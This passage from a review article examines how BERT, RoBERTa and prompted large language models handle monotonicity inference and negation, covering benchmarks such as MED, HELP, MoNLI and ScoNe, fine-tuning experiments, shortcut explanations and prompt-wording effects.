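The first score probably comes from treating every context as upward, which happens to give the correct answer here. The second is what we would expect if BERT had learned that a downward operator reverses the direction of inference but not that a second one reverses it back. BERT gave the answer that fits a downward position about as often on doubly reversed items (71.3%), where it is wrong, as on real downward items (70.3%), where it is correct.

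These 240 doubly reversed items, where BERT would have had to combine two operators, also account for most of the accuracy it lost on upward inferences after retraining with HELP. The drop from 82.7% to 76.0% amounts to about 122 items, and about 109 of them are doubly reversed. On the other 1,580 upward items, BERT's accuracy fell only from about 84% to 83%.

HELP contained some double reversals, but possibly too few. For example, Yanaka and colleagues' sample pair for the downward group goes from "If there's no water, there's no whisky" to "If there's no facility, there's no whisky". The label is correct, but "water" is inside both "if" and "no", so its polarity is actually upward. They don't say how many such pairs HELP has.

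BERT's scores on pairs with "or" suggest that training with HELP taught it another crude rule, to prefer the longer sentence whenever there is a downward operator. Its score on pairs with "or" in downward contexts fell from 80.4% before HELP to 40.6% after. The rule would cause errors on these pairs because "or" makes a phrase both longer and more general, so the shorter sentence is usually the one to accept. If BERT had learned how downward contexts work, its score should have stayed high.

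Reliance on length would also explain where BERT improved most. On downward pairs that typically add or remove words and don't depend on a relation between two words, its accuracy rose from 18.8% to 71.2%. On downward pairs that do depend on such a relation, it rose only from 46.1% to 64.6%. Length can't explain all of the improvement, though, because it doesn't help when one noun replaces another.

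Some errors persisted even though HELP contains many relevant examples. Yanaka and colleagues examined 68 problems from GLUE and FraCaS that all their models got wrong. In 44 of them, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow, as with "He is either in London or in Paris" and "He is in London". In another 13, the hypothesis adds words and does follow. For instance, someone who doesn't want to keep entertaining people doesn't want to keep entertaining people who don't value their time. HELP contains about 21,000 problems of these two kinds, so Yanaka and colleagues concluded that the difficulty might not come from a lack of training data.

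BERT's accuracy on MED's downward conditionals also barely improved, rising from 15.8% to 20.0%, even though HELP includes sentences with "if", "when" and "unless".

### The balance between upward and downward examples

In their MED paper, Yanaka and colleagues also trained BERT on HELP's upward examples alone and, separately, on its downward examples alone, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. As the number of examples grew, BERT improved in the direction it was trained on and got worse in the other.

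This isn't surprising, because a model trained only on downward-monotone examples can get them all right by always reversing the direction of entailment, without using the operator.

Their experiment with mixed training sets is more informative. They kept the total at 5,000 examples and varied the proportions of upward and downward examples. As the downward share grew, BERT's upward accuracy fell, and once that share exceeded half of the set, BERT did better on downward than on upward inferences. BERT's scores therefore followed the majority direction, whereas a model that checked the operator should do well in both directions over a wide range of mixtures.

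Yanaka and colleagues think MultiNLI prevented this effect in the main experiment. HELP has almost three times as many downward as upward pairs, but MultiNLI is about ten times larger than HELP and has almost no downward inferences. Together, the two sets gave BERT examples of both directions.

### Fine-tuning on "not" with new nouns

Geiger and colleagues ran a cleaner test with MoNLI, whose sentence pairs differ by a single noun. They split the 1,202 items with "not" so that the training and test parts shared no replaced words. The training part has 1,002 items, on subjects such as people, instruments and food. The test part has 200, of which 152 involve dogs or buildings.

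A model that only memorised how particular words behave after "not" would fail this test, because the test requires it to apply the reversal to nouns it has never seen reversed.

The models were trained on SNLI first and then on some of the MoNLI training items. For each model, Geiger and colleagues report the version with the best average score on the SNLI and MoNLI test items. Choosing versions by their test scores makes the reported scores slightly too high, but not by enough to matter here.

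| Model | SNLI before | SNLI after | "Not" items before | "Not" items after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 65.9 | 22.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 56.9 | 39.4 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 90.5 | 2.2 | 90.0 |

Retraining on at most about a thousand examples corrected an error that remained after training on half a million SNLI pairs. BERT also kept its accuracy on SNLI, while ESIM lost 31 points.

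In further runs, BERT and ESIM did even better on the "not" items without SNLI training, scoring 96.7% and 98.0%. Both still had some earlier training on ordinary text, which for ESIM came as ready-made word vectors. When Geiger and colleagues removed that as well, BERT scored 62.3% and ESIM 35.5%. The models apparently learned from ordinary text which nouns are more general, and needed the MoNLI items only to learn the reversal.

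However, every training and test item contains "not", so a model could pass this test by reversing every time, whether or not the sentence has a negation. Geiger and colleagues didn't report how the fine-tuned models did on sentences without "not". BERT's stable SNLI score is only weak evidence that it didn't reverse everywhere, because few SNLI pairs depend on replacing a single word.

Rozanova and colleagues trained RoBERTa on HELP, which has examples of both upward and downward inferences, and then tested it on MoNLI. Its accuracy went from 95.2% to 94.7% on items without "not" and from 5.3% to 98.7% on items with it. A model that always reversed its answers would have failed the items without "not", so RoBERTa had learned to take the negation into account, at least in sentences like these.

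The retraining results are the best evidence that the original failure came from missing examples. They don't show that the models can work out the scope of an operator, because CBOW ignores word order and still scored 95.5% on the "not" items after fine-tuning. Geiger and colleagues consider their behavioural results weak evidence about how BERT solves the task, and went on to examine its internal vectors.

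### Generated sentences with more operators

*Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) obtained a similar result with more operators and longer sentences. The researchers wrote a small grammar with a vocabulary of about 100 words and used it to generate two monotonicity datasets. The simple one has five quantifiers and at most one relative clause per example. The hard one has 14 quantifiers and up to three relative clauses. In one pair, "All black mammals saw exactly 5 stallions who danced" entails "A brown or black poodle saw exactly 5 stallions who danced" (assuming there are black poodles). Ccg2mono marked the polarities, and the grammar is restricted enough that the researchers could be sure the marks were correct.

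After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT averaged 62.8% on the two monotonicity datasets, not much better than the 56.7% of a simple network trained only on the hypotheses. Further training on up to 3,000 of the new examples, which took a few minutes, raised BERT's average to 97.8%. The researchers tried many training settings to find the best compromise between the new task and the old one. Across the two monotonicity datasets and six others about basic logic, this retraining lowered BERT's MultiNLI accuracy by an average of 1.3 points.

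BERT also did well when all the nouns and verbs in the sentences were new, so it hadn't just memorised the vocabulary. But the datasets may not require much grammar. The decomposable attention model, which Richardson and colleagues describe as insensitive to word order, reached 93.5%. If a model can score that highly without using word order, BERT's 97.8% is little evidence that it computes polarity from the structure of a sentence.

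Richardson and colleagues left open whether models would generalise beyond such narrow datasets. Rozanova and colleagues later found some transfer. Training on the simple dataset raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MED from 46.1% to 70.1%. After training on both datasets, the model scored only 49.8% on MED and exactly 50% on each half of MoNLI. A model that always answered "entailment" would get similar scores, so that training run probably failed altogether, and we can't conclude much from it about the harder sentences.

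### New combinations of familiar parts

A stricter test is whether models can handle new combinations of words and operators they already know, an ability philosophers and linguists call systematicity. *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2020) tested four aspects of it by controlling which combinations the models saw in training.

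The experiment used sentences generated from a grammar with eight quantifiers. Four are upward in both arguments ("some", "at least three", "more than three", "a few") and four are downward in both ("no", "at most three", "less than three", "few"). The experiment combined these with seven kinds of replacement, such as swapping in a hyponym or adding an adjective, a relative clause or an "or" phrase. Half of the sentence pairs are entailments, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The calculus supplied the labels, and an automatic theorem prover confirmed all of them.

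The experiments used three models trained on these sentences: BERT, an LSTM that reads one word at a time, and a TreeLSTM that combines words in the order given by a parse tree.

The hardest version tested the models on new pairings of quantifier and replacement. In training, they saw one quantifier with every kind of replacement, and every quantifier with one kind of replacement. For example, they might learn that "some small dogs ran" entails "some dogs ran" and that "no animals ran" entails "no dogs ran", and then have to judge whether "no dogs ran" entails "no small dogs ran". BERT scored about 75%, while the other two models were close to chance. After training on all the replacements for one more upward and one more downward quantifier, BERT reached 100% on the remaining quantifiers. The other two improved but never reached 100%.

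The models did generalise, but how well depended on sentence structure. Yanaka and colleagues put "slowly" or "near the shore" at the front of the test sentences, which doesn't affect the inference. In another version, they moved the replaced phrase into the object, as in "Some tiger touched several small dogs". Accuracy fell significantly for all the models, and it fell further the more the structure differed from that of the training sentences. They infer that the models tended to rely on the beginning of the sentence pair. A rule such as "look at the first word" would work in training but fail when the first word is "slowly".

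**New quantifiers in embedded clauses.** Training included every quantifier in simple sentences, but only some quantifiers in sentences with a relative clause. The test used the remaining quantifiers in relative clauses, as in "Several animals that chased several dogs ran". BERT did slightly better than chance, and the other two models did no better than chance. Adding more quantifiers to the embedded training sentences didn't help.

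The researchers next trained the models on sentences up to a certain depth and tested them on deeper ones. A sentence of depth 1 has no embedded clause, and each additional level adds one. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Depths in training | Depth in test | BERT | LSTM | TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 86.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 49.9 | 45.8 | 48.4 |
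| 1 to 3 | 4 | 77.9 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| 1 to 3 | 5 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 49.6 |

BERT scored 100% at every depth included in its training data. It did fairly well one level deeper, though its scores varied by around 10 points between runs, and it was near chance two levels deeper. The TreeLSTM generalized better than BERT from depth 2 to depth 3, but it was no better on the deepest sentences.

**Simpler sentences.** In the last test, which reversed the previous one, Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT only on sentences of depth 3, such as "Some animals which chased some cats which followed some dogs ran". It scored 100% on new sentences of that depth but 49.6% on simple sentences such as "some dogs ran". The other models also scored about chance on the simple sentences, and training on depth 4 or 5 gave the same result.

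This result is hard to reconcile with the model having learned the monotonicity calculus, which finds the polarity of a deeply embedded word by combining the effects of the operators above it, one at a time. A model that did this correctly for three operators would also do it correctly for one.

The study used training sets of up to 300,000 examples, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause of these failures, but the examples may have been too uniform. If every training sentence follows one of a few structures, a model can succeed by learning what each position in those structures contributes. Training may have encouraged this, since the models went through the data up to 25 times without dropout, a common technique for preventing overfitting. Yanaka and colleagues point out that one could add sentences that begin with an adverb, but would then have to supply all the combinations again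 for each new structure.

Yanaka and colleagues also mixed in MultiNLI to see whether ordinary training data would interfere. Adding it to training on depths 1 and 2 lowered BERT's accuracy at depth 3 from 75.2% to 67.8%. They report that the models tended to misjudge entailments whose hypothesis contains a phrase that isn't in the premise, a pattern that MultiNLI discourages. The effect isn't consistent, however, so it isn't direct evidence that MultiNLI rewards a harmful shortcut. When training went up to depth 3, adding MultiNLI raised accuracy at depth 4 by 14 points for the LSTM and 8 points for the TreeLSTM.

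### Parse trees and direct training on direction

If the models fail because they handle grammar poorly, giving them a parse might help. *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning* (Chen, 2021) describes a network that reads a dependency parse of each sentence and combines words from the bottom of the tree upwards. It gives more weight to the branches that seem most relevant, then compares the premise with the hypothesis. After training on HELP and a fifth of MultiNLI, the network scored 75.7% on MED (81.4% on upward pairs and 74.5% on downward pairs). BERT had scored 71.6% after training on HELP and all of MultiNLI.

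The four-point lead may not come from the trees, because the two models were trained on different mixtures of data. Chen used only part of MultiNLI to save training time, which also made HELP's downward examples a larger share of the training data.

Chen also removed or replaced parts of the network to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell to 69.1% without the component that compares different parts of the sentences, and to 58.6% with an ordinary LSTM in place of the tree-based one. Chen concludes that the tree contributes the most. But the scores for the ordinary LSTM version match those for the complete network trained on MultiNLI alone in every column, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

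Chen repeated the comparison with HELP as the only training data, and the version without the tree scored 49.5%. A model that always answered "non-entailment" would get the same score on MED. The separate upward and downward scores also match that strategy, except that they are swapped. The network apparently learned nothing useful in that run, so we can't determine from either comparison how much the parse helped.

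The complete network also generalised poorly to generated sentences. The version that scored 75.7% on MED scored only 46.0% on Richardson and colleagues' simple dataset with the contradictions removed. Adding that dataset's training examples to the training data raised the network's score there to 97.8% and its MED score to 81.5%. In a later paper, Chen and Gao write that embedding logical information directly in a neural model is difficult, and they favour logical systems with neural components, such as NeuralLog.

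Rozanova and colleagues changed the training task instead of the architecture. Entailment labels don't explicitly mark a context's direction, so they first trained RoBERTa to classify contexts as upward or downward, using sentences from HELP with a gap marked "x". For example, "There were no x today" is labeled "downward", and "Some x are allergic to wheat" is labeled "upward". RoBERTa classified new contexts almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.6%. The researchers then trained it on HELP's entailment pairs as usual.

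| RoBERTa's training | MED upward | MED downward | MED overall | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI only | 82.1 | 25.8 | 46.1 | 94.1 |
| MultiNLI, then HELP | 64.5 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| MultiNLI, then directions, then HELP | 65.2 | 85.1 | 76.4 | 81.0 |

The additional step made almost no difference on MED. On MoNLI, it raised overall accuracy from 96.5% to 98.1%. Its clearest benefit was that RoBERTa lost less accuracy on SNLI, scoring 82.3% instead of 74.4%.

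So RoBERTa could classify the direction of a context, but this didn't improve its inferences much. The contexts used to test this classification came from HELP, and RoBERTa may have been worse at recognising direction in MED's wider range of sentences. Or it may have recognised the direction but not used it when choosing an answer. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

The table again shows the trade-off between directions. RoBERTa's upward accuracy on MED fell by about 18 points, compared with about 7 for BERT. RoBERTa also lost 11 points on MultiNLI, while BERT lost less than half a point. A likely reason is that BERT was trained on MultiNLI and HELP together, while RoBERTa's final training stage used only HELP.

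### Weighing the explanations

A lack of training examples is a good explanation for the original error with "not". If the models had been unable to represent a reversal, RoBERTa could not have learned to get both halves of MoNLI right.

But if a lack of examples were the only cause, we would expect BERT to guess, and its wrong answers were consistent. The shortcut explanation accounts for this consistency, because when almost every replacement in the training data is in an upward position, treating all positions as upward is simple and causes few errors. Retraining on HELP may have taught a similar but more complex shortcut. If most of the downward operators in a training set appear alone, a model can do well by reversing the direction of inference whenever one appears, but it will then fail when there are two.

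More examples of double reversal would probably fix some of the failure. The 2020 study trained BERT on sentences with every combination of its quantifiers, including two downward ones, and BERT got them all right as long as the test sentences had the same structure. BERT could therefore learn the correct answers for double reversals, but it didn't learn a procedure that it could apply to other structures.

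The third explanation, weak composition over syntax, has the most support here. The evidence comes mainly from artificial sentences and models of modest size, and none of these studies tested whether training on a large and varied set of nested sentences would produce a more general rule. Adding examples of each structure separately cannot fully solve the problem, because English clauses can be embedded to any depth. A model has to generalise beyond the depths it has seen, and BERT did so for one additional level but not for two.

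## How prompted large language models perform

Most available scores for prompted language models on monotonicity tests come from 2023 models or very small ones. Studies of stronger models from 2026 test related skills, such as applying a rule that contains "not".

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on monotonicity items

Chen and Gao (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on a mixture of MED, the generated sentences of Richardson and colleagues, and 500 more pairs that people wrote and labelled. The prompt described the task and the possible answers, then gave the premise and a question. Some versions also included worked examples.

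GPT-3.5 scored 56.9% with no examples and 58.7% with sixteen examples of each label, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3 scored within two points of 50% in every setting. Google's FLAN-T5-XXL, which has a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters and was trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, scored 58.7% with no examples.

Chen and Gao describe these results as random performance, but an average over both directions can be close to chance even when a model isn't guessing. BERT, for example, scored close to chance overall on MED while getting most upward pairs right and most downward pairs wrong.

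In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) asked each model whether the second text in a pair was true, false or neutral given the first. They used 100 MED pairs labelled entailment and 100 labelled neutral. The table shows the percentage of each answer for each label.

| | Entailment pairs: "entailment" | Neutral pairs: "neutral" | Neutral pairs: "contradiction" |
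|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25 | 28 | 50 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 43 | 42 | 21 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70 | 56 | 11 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 35 | 19 |
| People | 89 | 94 | 1 |

If we count "contradiction" as non-entailment, as MED does, GPT-3.5 got 78% of the neutral pairs right and GPT-4 got 67%. The average over both kinds of pair is 51.5% for GPT-3.5 and 68.5% for GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 average is roughly in line with Chen and Gao's result for the same version of the model.

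The table doesn't give separate accuracies for upward and downward contexts, but about 76% of the entailment pairs in MED are downward. If the sample had a similar mix, a model that treated every context as upward would have accepted only about 24 of the 100 entailments. GPT-4 accepted 70, so it must have accepted at least about 46 of the roughly 76 downward ones. It was unreliable, but it wasn't consistently making BERT's error of treating downward contexts as upward.

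GPT-3.5's answers fit a general bias against answering "entailment" better than they fit the upward rule. It accepted 25 entailments, about what the rule predicts, but it accepted 22% of the neutral pairs, where the rule predicts around 45%.

Versions of the same model also favoured different answers. GPT-4's March 2023 version got 88% of the neutral pairs right, against 56% for the June version. Basmov and colleagues found that the earlier version leaned towards "neutral" and the later one towards "entailment", so a high score on one label may be weak evidence of reasoning.

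Another test put the premise inside a phrase such as "I think". "I think she planted blue and purple pansies" doesn't entail that she planted pansies, because the speaker may be mistaken. Adding the phrase lowered the share of pairs that GPT-4 labeled "entailment" from 70% to 44%, which is still far too high.

### Do larger models do worse on "few"?

In 2022, James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen reported that larger models handled "few" worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They took 120 phrases such as "postmen carry", put "most", "few" or a similar expression in front, and compared the probabilities that models gave to two possible next words. "Mail" should be more probable than "oil" after "most postmen carry", but they expected the reverse after "few postmen carry".

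In *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2023) argues that this test doesn't measure the effect of the quantifier. When Gupta removed the quantifiers, the graphs of accuracy against model size looked almost identical. Larger models give "mail" a higher probability because postmen typically carry mail, and the test counts this as correct after "most" and as an error after "few".

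Gupta reanalysed the same data by keeping the next word fixed and changing the quantifier. "Mail" should be less probable after "few postmen carry" than after "most postmen carry". The models improved with size on this measure, but the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, reached only about 61%.

In another comparison, Gupta checked whether adding a quantifier to the bare phrase moved the probability in the right direction. Larger models did better with "few" and worse with "most", the opposite of the 2022 result. The decline for "most" is hard to interpret because "Postmen carry mail" is already a general claim, so there is no strong reason to expect "most" to make "mail" more likely.

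Truong and colleagues (2023) reported a related pattern for negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), they found that larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less, unless the models had been trained to follow instructions.

The studies of "few" test next-word prediction, which is a different task from inference. A model could lower the probability of "mail" after "few postmen carry" and still reject the inference from "few people ride a bike to work" to "few people ride a heavy bike to work". The models tested are also several generations old, so we shouldn't expect either trend to hold for current ones.

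### ScoNe and the newest scores

A model can pass MoNLI's negated items by reversing its answer whenever "not" appears. ScoNe, which She and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether a model also takes the scope of the negation into account. *LangProBe* (2025), a benchmark that includes ScoNe, describes its items as sets of six in which the scope of one or two negations affects the entailment. Sentences like these show the difference:

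- "Ann doesn't own a dog" entails "Ann doesn't own a poodle".
- "Ann, who isn't tall, owns a dog" doesn't entail "Ann, who isn't tall, owns a poodle", because "not" doesn't cover "dog".
- "It isn't true that Ann doesn't own a dog" doesn't entail the same sentence with "poodle", because the two negations cancel.

A model would get the last two wrong if it reversed its answer exactly once whenever a sentence contained negation, regardless of how many negations there were or what they covered.

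Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, used ScoNe and the negated part of MoNLI. BERT and RoBERTa scored above 99% on several test subsets after fine-tuning on the matching training sets. These scores were too close to the maximum to compare models well, so Tan and Blanco trained the models on SNLI instead.

They also prompted three small language models, two versions of Llama 3.2 and one of Qwen2, with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Some of these models first had extra training on Wikipedia, predicting from one sentence whether the next contained a negation. This training improved results on all five of the study's benchmarks, including the two for inference. Across the benchmarks, training on words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "impossible" and "careless", produced the largest gains, and training on single words such as "not" helped less.

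As of early December 2026, searches of the preprint server arXiv found no MED, MoNLI or ScoNe scores for the strongest current models, though such scores may exist elsewhere. How well these models handle monotonicity is therefore an open question. The 2023 results don't establish that they still fail, because today's models differ from GPT-4 in size, training and the amount of reasoning they write before answering.

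### Negation in recent models

To work out a word's polarity, a model has to identify which words a negation covers. In "I do not call customer service often", for instance, the negation covers "call customer service often". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested this ability in GPT-J-6B, an older open model, and Qwen3-4B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples but no instructions.

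The scores depended heavily on the required output. Qwen3-4B was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out the negated part of the sentence, 69.8% when it had to put brackets around that part, 32.6% when it had to give only the last word of that part, and 0% when it had to mark every token with a 0 or a 1. A model that can copy out the whole phrase should easily be able to give its last word, so part of the difficulty was probably working out the task from the examples.

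Finding the scope of "not" is a step towards monotonicity reasoning, but it involves no inference. A model could do it perfectly and still fail to reverse the direction of replacement inside that scope.

Small models can also do well on inferences that involve negation alone. In one test from *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026), models judged a claim from three statements, one of which affirmed or denied the same event. Qwen3-8B scored 98.9% and Phi-4 Mini scored 89.4%. These items test sentence polarity and don't involve replacing a phrase with a more general or more specific one.

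**Following a stated rule for "not".** *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) introduced NAF-Bench, which tests whether models can apply a particular meaning of "not" to a set of rules. In logic programming, "not p" often means that p can't be proved. Conventions differ on what to conclude when rules depend on each other in a circle. For example, if A holds when B doesn't, and B holds when A doesn't, there are two consistent outcomes, one with A and one with B. A follows under a "credulous" reading, which requires it to hold in at least one outcome, but not under a "skeptical" reading, which requires it to hold in both. A third convention leaves A undefined, and under a fourth the proof procedure never finishes.

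The main test set has 120 such programs, written in English, with answers checked by logic solvers. When the prompt named the convention, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the convention. They also changed their answers in more than half of cases when the researchers only reordered the rules.

NAF-Bench shows that some recent models can apply a precise definition of a logical word through many steps of reasoning, at least for programs of the size tested. It doesn't test whether "dog" can replace "poodle" in a sentence.

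**Answering a negated question.** In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that models had answered correctly. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid would be a reasonable answer to the new question. The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

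When the models did change their answer, they nearly always gave something of the right kind, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues take this as a failure to process negation, and they checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous. Still, people rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, and a model may treat such a question as a mistake. In a monotonicity test, the model is given both sentences and judges whether one follows from the other, so it doesn't have to come up with an answer of its own.

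Claude Sonnet 5 got everything right on one negation test and failed two out of five cases on another. We can't predict its score on MED from either result, because "understanding negation" is not a single ability.

### Inference with "probably"

Hasan and colleagues come closer to testing monotonicity, because two of their thirteen inference patterns are upward replacements, which replace a proposition inside "probably" with a more general one. In one, if it is probable that Savir and Ashwin will be at the party, it is probable that Savir will be. In the other, if Savir will probably attend the event, he will probably attend or give a presentation. The remaining patterns include valid steps from "must" to "probably" and invalid ones from "might" to "probably". None of the patterns replaces a phrase in a downward position, so the benchmark can't test whether a model reverses the direction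 of inference there.

Twenty-nine models were tested on 14,320 generated prompts, mostly without written reasoning. To expose models that favour one answer, each model's score is the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and the other on questions whose correct answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 50%. Only nine models scored above 50%. Gemma 4 31B scored highest with 67.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 64.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.0%.

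Negated questions such as "Is it false that...?" account for much of the stronger models' poor performance in these figures. On questions without negation, Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.7% of the valid inferences and rejected 98.0% of the invalid ones. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 89.2% and 87.0%. Many of the smaller models were biased even on these questions, and only ten of the 29 scored above 50% on both the valid and the invalid inferences.

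### Word frequency as a possible shortcut

BERT and RoBERTa tended to treat every context as upward. If newer models still tend to do this, word frequency may be part of the reason. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, so a model could get many upward inferences right by favoring hypotheses with more common words.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that in WordNet verb pairs such as "whisper" and "talk", the more general verb was on average about three times as frequent. The training data shows the same tendency, though only slightly in MultiNLI, where the hypothesis tends to have more common verbs than the premise in entailment pairs and rarer verbs in other pairs.

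They then tested models on simple sentence pairs that differ in their verb phrase. They split the pairs by whether frequency points to the correct label or the wrong one. The results below are AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate entailments from non-entailments. A perfect AUC is 100.

| Model | Frequency agrees with label | Frequency conflicts with label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 |
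| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning on extra inference data helped Llama-3-8B a great deal on pairs where frequency agreed with the label and hardly at all on the others, as we would expect if the model had mainly learned to rely on frequency. The effect was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, the largest that Cheng and colleagues tested. The two groups of pairs may also differ in other ways that make one harder.

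This could explain errors in downward contexts, where a valid inference usually replaces a general word with a more specific one, which is often rarer. But Cheng and colleagues didn't separate upward from downward contexts, so this explanation is conjecture.

"Dog" is more specific than "mammal" but also more common, and "Ann doesn't own a mammal" entails "Ann doesn't own a dog". A model that relies on word frequency should accept this inference, while one that treats every context as upward monotone should reject it. Testing enough pairs like this, with and without "not", would show which shortcut a model uses, if it uses either.

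### Learning "more than" and "less than" from examples

Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, compared upward and downward monotonicity in quantifiers. The models had to learn an unknown quantifier from 20 labelled examples. Each example contained a number of objects, the number Alice had, and a question about whether this was "the desired quantity". The quantifier meant either "more than" some fraction, which is upward monotone in its second argument, or "less than" that fraction, which is downward monotone. In a control version, the prompt included the quantifier's meaning. The table shows accuracy for the fraction one half, where guessing gives 50%.

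| Model | More than half, learned | Less than half, learned | More than half, stated | Less than half, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 77.2 | 41.8 | 84.2 | 77.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 90.6 | 44.2 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| K2-65B | 92.8 | 78.4 | 94.2 | 92.8 |

The models could apply "less than half" when the prompt stated it, but had much more trouble learning it from examples. Wang suggests that downward quantifiers are more complex because they contain a hidden negation ("less than half" means "not at least half"), and that models prefer simpler concepts.

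The phrase "the desired quantity" may also contribute to the problem. If someone wants a certain quantity of boxes, having more is usually fine, but having fewer isn't. A model that interpreted the phrase in its ordinary sense would tend to answer "yes" for large numbers, which would help with "more than half" and hurt with "less than half". Replacing the phrase with a made-up word would remove this effect.

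The task tests whether a model can decide if a quantifier applies to a situation, not whether it can infer what follows from a sentence containing that quantifier. A model may label every case of "less than half" correctly and still fail to infer "less than half own a poodle" from "less than half own a dog". The experiment is therefore evidence that some models learn upward concepts more easily, which might or might not affect how they reason with familiar words like "few".

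### The wording of the question

Prompted models' scores depend on the prompt as well as the test sentences. Basmov and colleagues had to write a separate prompt for Llama 2 because their original one gave only 39% accuracy on SNLI, while the new one gave 61%. Even the better GPT-3.5-era prompts reached only about 71% on SNLI, so some of the errors on MED probably came from the three-way answer format rather than from monotonicity.

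Hasan and colleagues found a much larger effect. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 67.7% for "Does it follow that...?" and 29.2% for "Does it not follow that...?". They scored the negated question literally, counting "no" as correct if the conclusion follows. But in ordinary English, "Does it not follow that Savir might be there?" is a way of suggesting that it does follow, and "yes" is a natural reply.

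The stronger models seem to have read it that way. Opus 4.7 scored 78.1% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 20.8% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Scoring the second kind of question by its everyday meaning raises 20.8% to 79.2%, almost the same as the first result. The same comparison for Sonnet 4.6 gives 78.5% and 82.5%. A model can thus draw the right inference and still score very low because it interprets the question differently from the person who wrote the answer key.

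"Follows" has a similar problem, because a typical prompt doesn't specify that the strict definition applies. For some words, even the strict answer is disputed. Choi points out that semanticists disagree about "only", which Kai von Fintel analyses as downward entailing in a weaker sense. On that analysis, "only John ate vegetables" implies "only John ate kale" if we assume that John ate kale. Someone who doesn't assume this will reject the inference, and prompts rarely specify whether to assume it.

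The NAF-Bench results suggest that defining "follows" would help. When Bao and colleagues left the meaning of "not" open, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers on all 120 items, but their shared reading matched none of the four conventions. When the prompt named a convention, both models followed it without error. A monotonicity test that leaves "follows" undefined may likewise measure a model's default reading of the word rather than its ability to apply the strict reading.

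### Public test items and written reasoning

MED, MoNLI and ScoNe have been public for years, so newer models may have seen the items and their labels in training, which would make a high score hard to interpret. New items are easy to produce because the calculus gives the label for any sentence whose polarity is clear. Another option is to change "few" to "a few" in an old item. This often reverses the correct answer, so a model that had memorised the original would get the new version wrong.

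Asking a model to write out its reasoning can also change its scores. When Basmov and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain its reasoning before answering, it answered "neutral" more often, whether or not that was correct. This raised its scores on the neutral pairs and lowered them on almost all sets of entailments. In a sample of explanations from all their tasks, which they checked by hand, half of the correct answers followed a wrong explanation.

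GPT-3.5 was an early chat model, and later results are more encouraging. Bao and colleagues asked their three open models to state the truth value of each proposition before giving a final answer. Accuracy on one set of programs rose from 59% to 82% for the best model, and by 7 and 13 points for the other two. A model can also find a word's polarity in small steps, by listing the operators above the word and counting the reversals. For that reason alone, models that reason in writing may do much better on MED than GPT-3.5 did.

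Answers without written reasoning would still be worth measuring. Basmov and colleagues tested without worked examples partly because people seldom ask a model whether one sentence entails another. The inference is usually a small step in another task, such as answering a question about a document, and a model that can work out the direction of entailment when asked may not do so there.

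## What probes and interventions find inside the models

After training on HELP, RoBERTa answered almost every MoNLI item correctly, but it could have done so without computing polarity. A model that simply reverses the direction of inference whenever "not" appears anywhere in the sentence would get every item right. A harder test set could rule out this shortcut, but a model might use a different shortcut to pass the harder set.

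Wrong answers don't show whether a model lacks information about the direction of a context or has that information but doesn't use it. To find out, researchers either read the model's internal vectors with a small classifier or change the vectors and see whether the answer changes.

### How a probe works

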